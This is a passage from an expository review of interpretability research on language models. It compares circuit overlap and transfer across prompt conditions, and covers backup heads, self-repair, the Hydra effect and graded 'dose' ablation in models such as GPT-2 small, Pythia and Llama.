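An overlap score depends on which parts researchers count. The circuits for IOI prompts with one and two Marys share all their heads but only 92% of their connections. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by component, then by connection, then by connection and direction together, and the groups became clearer with each finer comparison. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers, about 10,300 possible connections between them by the team's count, and about 659,000 combinations of connection and direction.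 Dividing a model more finely gives two circuits more ways to differ. "The circuit changed" can therefore mean that the model used different heads, or that the same heads exchanged slightly different information.

The score also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random selections of 5% of a model's connections would have an average overlap of about 0.03, and two of 20% would average about 0.11. The circuits for the senators and teachers prompts have an overlap of only 0.13, but they are small, with 712 and 754 connections out of roughly 30,000. They share 164 connections, about nine times as many as expected by chance.

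The comparison also counts every connection equally, however much it matters. A search that keeps the top 200 connections includes number 200 and leaves out number 201, even if their scores are almost identical. Two circuits can therefore differ in many minor connections but share the few that matter most. Méloux and colleagues say that weighting connections by importance might reveal such a stable core in circuits that otherwise look unstable.

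Even a weighted score would only compare the parts of two circuits. It would count head 9.9 as shared even though its signals differ, and heads 3.2 and 4.7 as different even though their signals are similar. Researchers need transfer tests to find out whether two circuits do the same thing.

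## Testing whether different circuits do different work

Makou and colleagues ran several transfer tests of circuits and activations on a copying task whose conditions differed only in how common the words were.

### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target. In a shorter version, "lamp river coat stone moss lamp river", the correct next word is "coat". The meaning of the words doesn't help, so the model has to find where the repeated words first appeared and copy the word that followed them, as induction heads do.

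Makou's team sorted words by how often they appear in the Pythia models' training text and formed four frequency bands, each with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A control condition mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. For each band and the control, the team made three sets of prompts and searched for a circuit on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, got 30–67% of the prompts right, depending on the band, while the others got at least 92.9% right.

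The search method, ACDC, ablates one connection at a time and permanently removes it if the output hardly changes. Suppose connections X and Y carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Once the method has removed X, it has to keep Y. A slightly different set of prompts might lead it to keep X and remove Y, although the model hasn't changed.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of the connections found in all five conditions, as a share of the full circuit's |
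|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation between circuits was present even within a single band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385.

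Other results looked more like specialisation. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger and transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the prompts with common words right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute the better transfer to size, since a larger circuit tends to contain most of a smaller one.

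To test for specialisation more directly, they took the connections found in all five conditions and added the remaining connections from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. In the other models, the increase on other bands was 81–96% of the increase on the circuit's own band.

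The researchers describe the added connections as those found in only one condition, but they seem to have added everything outside the shared set, including connections that two, three or four conditions have in common. In every model, the increase equals the entire difference between the shared connections and the full circuit, yet they report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If so, the high transfer is less surprising.

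Circuits still had an advantage of two or three points on their own bands. Makou's team consider this a side effect of resampling ablation, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation. But with zero ablation the three largest models could hardly do the task, so there was almost no performance to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in these models was about 5–7 points, though this was not statistically significant. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

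The connections found in at least three of the five conditions could do nearly everything the full circuits did. In the models above 70 million parameters, they closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the connections common to all five conditions and the full circuit. The example of X and Y shows how this can happen. If three searches keep X and two keep Y, neither connection appears in all five circuits, but X appears in most.

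The team also swapped activations without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the last word of a prompt from one band, inserted it into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in the network (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B). By then the stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would just move that answer to the other prompt and show little about how the model found it.

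The models' answers did settle later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). The researchers don't know why.

### Counting whole components or single connections

Researchers can test a circuit in two ways, and Makou and colleagues found that the choice makes a large difference. The stricter test keeps only the connections the search selected, while the more lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit.

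The connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B scored about 12% accuracy on the strict test and about 97% on the lenient one. In Pythia-70M the gap was 22 points. A researcher using only the lenient test would conclude that a very incomplete circuit was almost perfect.

According to Makou's team, most circuit studies use the lenient kind of test. This test also makes transfer easier because it includes all of the heads' outputs, so two circuits with different connections from the same heads become almost identical.

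### A control with two real mechanisms

The finding that circuits transfer between frequency bands would mean little if the same tests found transfer everywhere, so Makou's team built a task with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a fixed table of pairs memorised in training.

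Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those same layers had the opposite effect. Before looking for circuits, the researchers had therefore shown that the two rules depended on different components in these six models.

The tests can detect separate mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

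This is an easy case, though, because the two rules give different answers and use different kinds of components. Two ways of copying a word that give the same answer would be harder to tell apart. Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether their tests would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.

The paper lists several other limits. The main results cover one task, one model family and one kind of variation. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, also found broad transfer between frequency bands, but it didn't include the activation swaps. The circuits don't specify token positions, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions and still pass the transfer test. Two bands could also pass while sending different information through the same connection. Both possibilities matter for the comparison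 with reworded prompts.

### The same sum as symbols, code and a word problem

A model can solve a problem in one format and fail on the same problem in another. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of multiplications right when they are written as Python code, 75% as bare symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues used such cases to test whether the formats depend on the same heuristic neurons.

For each format, they ranked the neurons in the second half of the model by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons in each layer and declined when they included more.

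In these layers, addition and subtraction depended mostly on the shared neurons. When the researchers mean-ablated the other neurons there, both stayed close to full faithfulness. Faithfulness fell quickly when they ablated only the shared neurons, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so these tests don't show whether the numbers also reach the last token by the same route in each format.

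The neurons' rule labels were only partly stable. For addition, 54% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with 20–25% for the other operations. These rates are well above the about 1–5% expected from randomly shuffled labels, but many neurons respond to somewhat different patterns when the format changes.

Naganna's team also took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. For example, a model might solve 57 + 68 as code but give a wrong answer to "57 + 68 =". In such cases, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the code prompt into the run on the bare sum. Copying the activations of around 50 of the top neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost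 none.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. The results also fit a simpler explanation. In Llama-3-8B, the answer is often readable by layer 19, and the researchers copied neuron activations from layer 16 through the last layer. The model had already computed 125 from the code prompt, so if the late neurons were passing this answer on, copying their activations would transfer it to the run on the bare sum.

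Naganna and colleagues describe a relevant control, in which the activations come from a problem with different numbers. For example, a researcher might copy activations from 31 + 40, solved as code, into the failed run on 57 + 68. If the model then answered 71, the activations would carry information about a particular answer. If it answered 125, they would help the model process the numbers in its own prompt. But the researchers report results only for matching numbers and for random neurons, so it remains unclear whether the neurons compute the answer or merely carry it.

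Even an answer of 71 wouldn't settle that question, because copying activations from neurons that computed 71 could have the same effect as copying them from neurons that received it from an earlier layer. Researchers could learn more by copying only the activations from layers 16–18, before the answer becomes readable. They could also look for the neurons that matter when a model repeats a number from its prompt. If these were largely the same neurons that matter for arithmetic, the three arithmetic formats might share a mechanism for writing numbers rather than one for adding them.

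### Digits and number words

Naganna's team selected neurons using only problems that the models solved. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also included problems that the models got wrong. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits and in three languages. For each format, they defined a model's circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect at the last token of the prompt.

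| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between two sets of equal size means they share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets would share 1%. The overlap between formats is therefore far above chance, but most of the important neurons differ.

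The circuits for words partly reflect how the models fail, because the models got most of the word versions wrong and the researchers measured each neuron's effect on whatever answer the model gave. These low overlaps therefore don't necessarily mean that models have separate mechanisms for digits and words.

To separate the two, de Varda and colleagues measured how much the neurons in the digit circuit contributed to the model's answer on each problem. The contribution was significantly higher on solved problems in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and nine for Italian. Using these neurons seems nearly necessary for success but not sufficient, because models almost always failed when the contribution was low, and succeeded more often but still made many mistakes when it was high.

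This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Naganna's team. The formats may share much of their successful arithmetic, even though the circuits for all answers overlap little. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the researchers used samples with the same share of correct answers in every format, each format's circuit, not just the digit circuit, helped to predict success in all the others.

There is less evidence that the shared neurons cause these successes. The researchers patched activations from 44 + 22 into 44 − 22 within a single format and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards its answer to the addition. Patching the digit circuit generally had more effect on problems the model solved. But they didn't copy activations from digits to words, which would have tested whether activations from one format work in the other.

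In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness better than the circuit did. It explained slightly more of the variation in correctness for English, and about two to four times as much for Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues also caution that we can't tell from shared neurons which algorithm the model runs.

### One agreement circuit in several kinds of sentence

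In the arithmetic and copying studies, researchers mostly found a circuit for each condition and then compared the circuits. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues instead found one circuit and tested it on other sentence patterns. They started with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", where the next verb must agree with "key", not the closer noun.

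In Pythia-1B, their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen a signal that distinguishes plural from singular. The head copies this signal to the last word, where eight more neurons influence the choice between "is" and "are".

The researchers measured the log-probability of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. This difference averaged 3.48 for singular subjects and −3.48 for plural ones. When they replaced the circuit's activations on the singular prompts with those from the matching plural prompts, the average fell to −2.29. The swap therefore had (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the effect of changing the subject. Mean ablation of the circuit reduced the difference by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76.

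They then repeated both tests on other sentences.

| What comes between the subject and the verb | Effect of swapping the circuit | Effect of ablating the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A prepositional phrase | 83% | 78% |
| A relative clause about the subject's own action | 89% | 86% |
| A relative clause with its own subject | 80% | 76% |
| Nothing | 78% | 67% |
| Various phrases in sentences from Wikipedia | 82% | 73% |

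In further tests, Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from one sentence pattern and used them to control the verb in another. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than finding the same components in both patterns, because the activations must carry the same information in a form that works in the new sentence. However, activations from sentences with nothing between subject and verb had little effect in the other patterns, and the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end of the prompt.

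Wu's team found two groups of agreement circuits with almost no overlap in GPT-2 small. Their findings may differ from these results because the two studies used different prompts and models. In Wu's prompts, the verb sometimes had to agree with the last word and sometimes with an earlier noun. All of Yao's patterns require the model to carry the subject's number past other words, except for simple sentences with nothing between the subject and verb. These simple sentences are the closest to Wu's last-word cases, and ablating the circuit affected them least.

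Yao and colleagues don't claim that their circuit is complete. They picked some of the neurons by hand, and another head also carries part of the signal. They also found that the main head changed during training while the model's accuracy stayed high. Two heads in layer 15 did most of the copying after 2,000 steps, but a head in layer 13 did most of it by the end.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

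Méloux and colleagues, who studied very small networks, use the statistical idea of *identifiability* to explain why searches may find different circuits for the same behaviour. A statistical model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. Explanations of their XOR network are far from identifiable, because it has 85 perfect circuits.

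When the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. None of the networks had only one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Two searches can therefore return different circuits even if the network has only one procedure. Non-identifiability also weakens the conclusions researchers can draw when a circuit transfers successfully. If several algorithms are compatible with the same activations, a circuit can work in every condition and researchers still won't know which algorithm it carries out.

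Makou's team see their results as evidence that the problem extends beyond toy networks. They think their circuits differ partly because the search is unstable and partly because many circuits are equally valid. They can't establish whether Pythia also contains independent pathways that are each sufficient for copying. To find out, they would have to ablate several circuits and see whether the others still work.

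It is also worth checking that a circuit describes the model well before testing whether it transfers. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) develops statistical tests for three criteria: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. The paper examines six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand fit the criteria well, while those discovered in trained transformers fit them to varying degrees.

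The copying circuits do well on two of these properties. Makou and colleagues found that each one beat 100 random circuits of the same size, and that removing any of them reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. By contrast, the IOI circuits that Wu's team found for single prompts in GPT-2 small missed much of the model's behaviour. If such a circuit failed on another wording, that could be because it was already incomplete on its own prompt.

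### What the template studies still need to test

The studies that reworded prompts found groups of distinct circuits, while those that changed word frequency or number format found largely shared mechanisms. These results are compatible because the studies changed different things and compared different parts of the models.

| Study | What changed | Parts compared | What the researchers swapped between conditions |
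|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections | Circuits and activations |
| Naganna and colleagues | Symbols, code or word problem | Neurons | Activations |
| de Varda and colleagues | Digits or number words | Neurons | Nothing between formats |
| Yao and colleagues | Sentence structure | Neurons and one head | Activations |
| Franco and colleagues | Wording and order of names | Signals within connections | Nothing |
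| Wu and colleagues | Wording and sentence structure | Connections | Circuits, for an example pair of prompts |

Changing the order of two names can change where the model can find the answer and which clues lead to it, since a clue such as "second in the pair" picks out the right name in only one order. Changing how common the words are does neither. A model would therefore more plausibly use separate methods for the two name orders than for rare and common words, so the copying results can't show that the IOI groups are only an effect of the search.

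The results also depend on whether a test examines connections or the signals they carry. Franco's team found that name mover head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. The kind of transfer test that Makou and colleagues used on copying would miss this, because keeping a connection preserves whatever information passes through it. Franco's method can detect the difference, but it can't show whether the head would work equally well with the other signal.

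The missing experiment would combine the two approaches on reworded prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, researchers could find several circuits for each name order, then run each circuit on both orders with only its selected connections kept. The performance of circuits found for the same order would show how much performance to expect when circuits differ only because the search is unstable. Researchers could then replace the signals that direct head 9.9's attention with those from the other name order and check whether the head still attends to the right name.

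If the circuits and signals worked in both orders, the groups would probably be different versions of one mechanism. If they worked on new prompts in their own order but failed in the other, that would be much stronger evidence for separate methods than low overlap is. For subject–verb agreement, the prompts should also keep the subject in the same position. Otherwise a circuit could fail only because the subject had moved.

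## Ablation experiments and backup components

Ablating a component can give a misleading result if another component can do the same job. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 whenever head A or head B supplies the right name, and 0 when neither does.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the whole behaviour depends on them.

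Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured something similar in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to choose the correct name from two. They set the outputs of attention heads to zero, individually and in groups. On their prompts, the intact model has a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate drops added up | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
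| The three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice the damage expected from their separate effects. The result only partly matches the toy example, though, because about half of the logit difference survived. Other parts of the model must therefore also favour the right name.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

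Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while working out the IOI circuit and describe them as the most surprising redundancy they found. Researchers now use the term *self-repair* for cases where a behaviour partly recovers after an ablation because other components' contributions change.

Gong and colleagues measured these changes by calculating how much each group of heads directly adds to the logit difference.

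| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The name movers' contribution disappeared, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The paper concentrates on the backup heads, whose contribution roughly tripled, but by the paper's figures they supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from the other heads, whose combined contribution changed from negative to positive. These include the two negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name, so some of the compensation may have come from these two heads lowering it less.

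Both kinds of change also appear in a much larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. Its *ablation effect* is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

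The researchers expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, they ablated one layer and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

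McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The name is a little exaggerated, since the later layer usually makes up only part of the loss. They describe these detailed examples as largely anecdotal, but they measured the mismatch between the two importance measures across the whole dataset.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

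IOI prompts and factual statements are narrow tests, and an entire attention layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. They calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

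If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Later components might compensate for almost none of a head's lost effect on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that was not clearly related to how much removing them harmed the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

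They did find two partial explanations. They found the first by ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention head or MLP layer in this model reads the output of a last-layer head, so no component should have been able to compensate for the loss of one, yet the researchers still measured self-repair. It came from *normalisation*, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model converts it to logits. A head that supports the right answer often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the remaining contributions to the logits.

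The change in the logit is

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the numbers the model divides by before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component did anything differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication.

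The other explanation is *erasure*, researchers' term for neurons partly cancelling what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the neuron appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

A few neurons often did much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens the researchers examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

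### Searching for backups after the damage

If a backup does nothing while the main component is working, researchers can't find it by removing it from the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, effect when removed, and influence on the output under small changes, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them.

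Their method therefore compares two states of the model:

1. Remove one head from the intact model and measure how much the predicted probabilities change.
2. Remove the three name movers, then remove the same head as well, and measure the additional change.
3. Subtract the first result from the second. The larger the increase, the more likely the head is to be a backup.

The researchers tested how well this ranking separates the eight known backup heads from the other 133. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 0.5.

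| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| By effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| By effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| By the increase between the two | 0.941 |
| By the increase, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to general damage to the model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team picked the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt the task, and in how much it changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of only about 0.40.

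The backups also partly compensate for the removal of the name movers. When the researchers held the eight known backups at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

The ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads are known backups. The other four may be backups that earlier work missed, since holding the method's top eight at their normal outputs caused a loss of 0.90, more than holding the known backups did. The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Across twelve further tests, which included other IOI heads and repeated random text, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it beat adding the next induction heads in only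 five.

### Ablation as a dose

The researchers in these studies all remove a component and observe what changes. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that removal is too crude to show what is happening. Comparing only two states can make a component that switches on when another fails look the same as one that always responds to the other in proportion. The three researchers changed an activation gradually to tell these cases apart.

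Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the *core*, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. If researchers set the activation to some value v, they apply a *dose* of

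λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1 it has its activation from the partner statement, so it signals the opposite answer. At λ = 0 its activation is halfway between these two and signals neither answer.

Every ordinary ablation sets the activation to some value, so it also applies a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, which makes the midpoint 2. On the true statement, zero ablation applies a dose of 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, it applies a dose of 2(2 − 0) / (3 − 1) = 2, which doubles the signal. Zero ablation doesn't remove the neuron's information in either case.

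Mean ablation comes closer to λ = 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but the dose varies between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose for two of the IOI name movers and found that it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. With resampling ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the activation.

### A straight-line response

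The researchers then measured how components after the core respond to each dose. They define a component's contribution, E, as the amount by which the model's preference for the right answer falls when they replace that component's activation with its value on the partner statement. They keep the core at the chosen dose throughout. A positive E means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

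E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. For example, a component might have own = 1 and γ = −3.

| Dose | Signal from the core | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Normal | 1 − 3 | −2 |
| λ = 0 | None | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| λ = −1 | Reversed | 1 + 3 | 4 |

Under this law, the component follows the same rule throughout, and only its input changes. Someone who compared only the first two rows might conclude that the damage had activated a backup, because the component goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ *counterweights* and those with a positive γ *relays*.

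The researchers tested 81 *directions*, mostly single neurons along with some parts of attention heads' outputs. They used the models' weights to find directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Sixty-eight had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Because the researchers selected candidates this way, the share of counterweights may not be as high in other parts of the models.

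A nonzero γ shows that a direction depends on the core, but not that the relationship is linear. To test for linearity, the researchers fitted lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model, but joining neighbouring measurements predicted them better, and so did a curve through the three original points. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear between −1 and 1, and it usually levels off beyond −1.

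Many counterweights never support the right answer within the range the models naturally produce. The strongest one in Qwen has an own value of about −1.79 and a γ of about −1.16. Its contribution is −2.95 at λ = 1, −1.79 at λ = 0 and −0.63 at λ = −1, so it opposes the right answer throughout. Yet removing the core's signal raises its contribution by 1.16, which would count as self-repair in an ablation study.

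Ahmad and colleagues also compared what the core neurons write to the residual stream with what each direction reads from it. A closer match generally went with a larger γ, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. This supports the idea that the dependence is built into the weights, but the match doesn't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. The same pattern appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

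### The dose law in the IOI circuit

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the IOI task. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and studied the known circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven had a reliable γ and a roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 10.7 was the strongest, with a γ of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next. It is one of the negative name movers, and earlier research found that it suppresses whatever name the model is about to output. Of the other six, five are heads that Ahmad and colleagues list as backups, and the sixth is head 10.0, the third regular name mover.

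Two of the remaining heads hardly responded. The last, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight.

The count of seven depends partly on the method. With a different replacement activation, all ten heads had a reliable γ. When the researchers left out the measurement at the normal dose, two of the heads no longer passed, and one head passed even though it comes before the core and so can't respond to it.

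Head 10.6, one of the heads that hardly responded in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, is Gong and colleagues' example of a dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. Whether a head appears to be a backup therefore depends heavily on the experiment. The two results could differ because Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured direct contributions, whereas Ahmad and colleagues altered only two and measured total effects.

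### Recruited backups or released opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant parts that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues say that the counterweights are already active in the intact model, so the ablation only releases them.

Removing one component can have the same effect under either account. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Component Q could be opposing P, subtracting 0.7 only while P is present. Or Q could be a backup that does nothing until P is removed and then adds 0.7.

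| Measurement | Q opposes P | Q is a spare |
|---|---|---|
| P's direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Q's contribution in the intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
| Drop when P is removed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drop when only Q is removed | −0.7 (the logit rises) | 0 |
| Drop when both are removed | 0.3 | 1 |

The last two rows distinguish the models, and for the eight backup heads in the IOI circuit, the figures fit the spare model better. Removing these heads alone lowers the logit difference by 0.30, so as a group they support the right answer in the intact language model. Removing the name movers alone lowers it by 0.28, but removing both groups lowers it by 1.30. If the backup heads had only been opposing the name movers, removing them as well would not have increased the drop so much.

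The backups seem to be active before any damage and to strengthen gradually, rather than lying dormant and switching on suddenly. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0% above normal. The backups already behave like name movers in the intact model. They attend to the right name about six times as much as other heads do, and their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers. Ranking heads by this shared activity alone identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93.

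The dose law predicts a straight-line response, but such a response doesn't require opposition. A component with own = 1 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 1 when the core gives no signal. It always helps, and it helps more when the core does less. It is still a counterweight by Ahmad's definition, which depends only on the sign of γ. In the Mistral results, for example, part of an attention head contributes about 0.22 normally and 0.30 at λ = 0.

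The evidence therefore supports different explanations for different components. Head 10.7 and the erasing neurons oppose the answer, but less strongly after an ablation. The backup heads are always partly active, and the name movers appear to suppress them. In the weights of GPT-2 small, the match between the core's output and the later heads' inputs predicts γ only for the inputs that determine where a head attends. This suggests that the name movers' output affects where later heads attend, although the evidence comes from only ten heads.

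Backup heads are also poor evidence against a task algorithm. They attend to the same name as the name movers and copy it, so they seem to carry out the same step.

### What importance scores leave out

P's true importance depends on which model it is in. If Q opposes P, the two together add only 0.3 to the logit in the intact model, so the ablation score of 0.3 correctly describes P's net effect and its direct effect of 1 exaggerates it. If Q is a spare, P contributes the full 1, and the ablation score understates its normal role. Q also gets a score of zero, although the model depends on it whenever P fails. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally reaches its answer would need a different score from one who wants to disable the behaviour. The second researcher would have to remove P and Q together.

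Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a manageable problem for circuit research, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out even if self-repair hides a large part of their effect. Borderline components are a greater risk, since researchers may wrongly include or leave them out when self-repair varies between them.

The dose law also makes studies harder to compare. If a component's contribution depends on the dose, two teams that ablate the same head in different ways can measure different amounts of self-repair, and the amount can differ between prompts even within one study. This may explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found, but nobody has tested it directly. They used ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner with the opposite answer, so it isn't clear how to define the dose.

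### How much normalisation contributes

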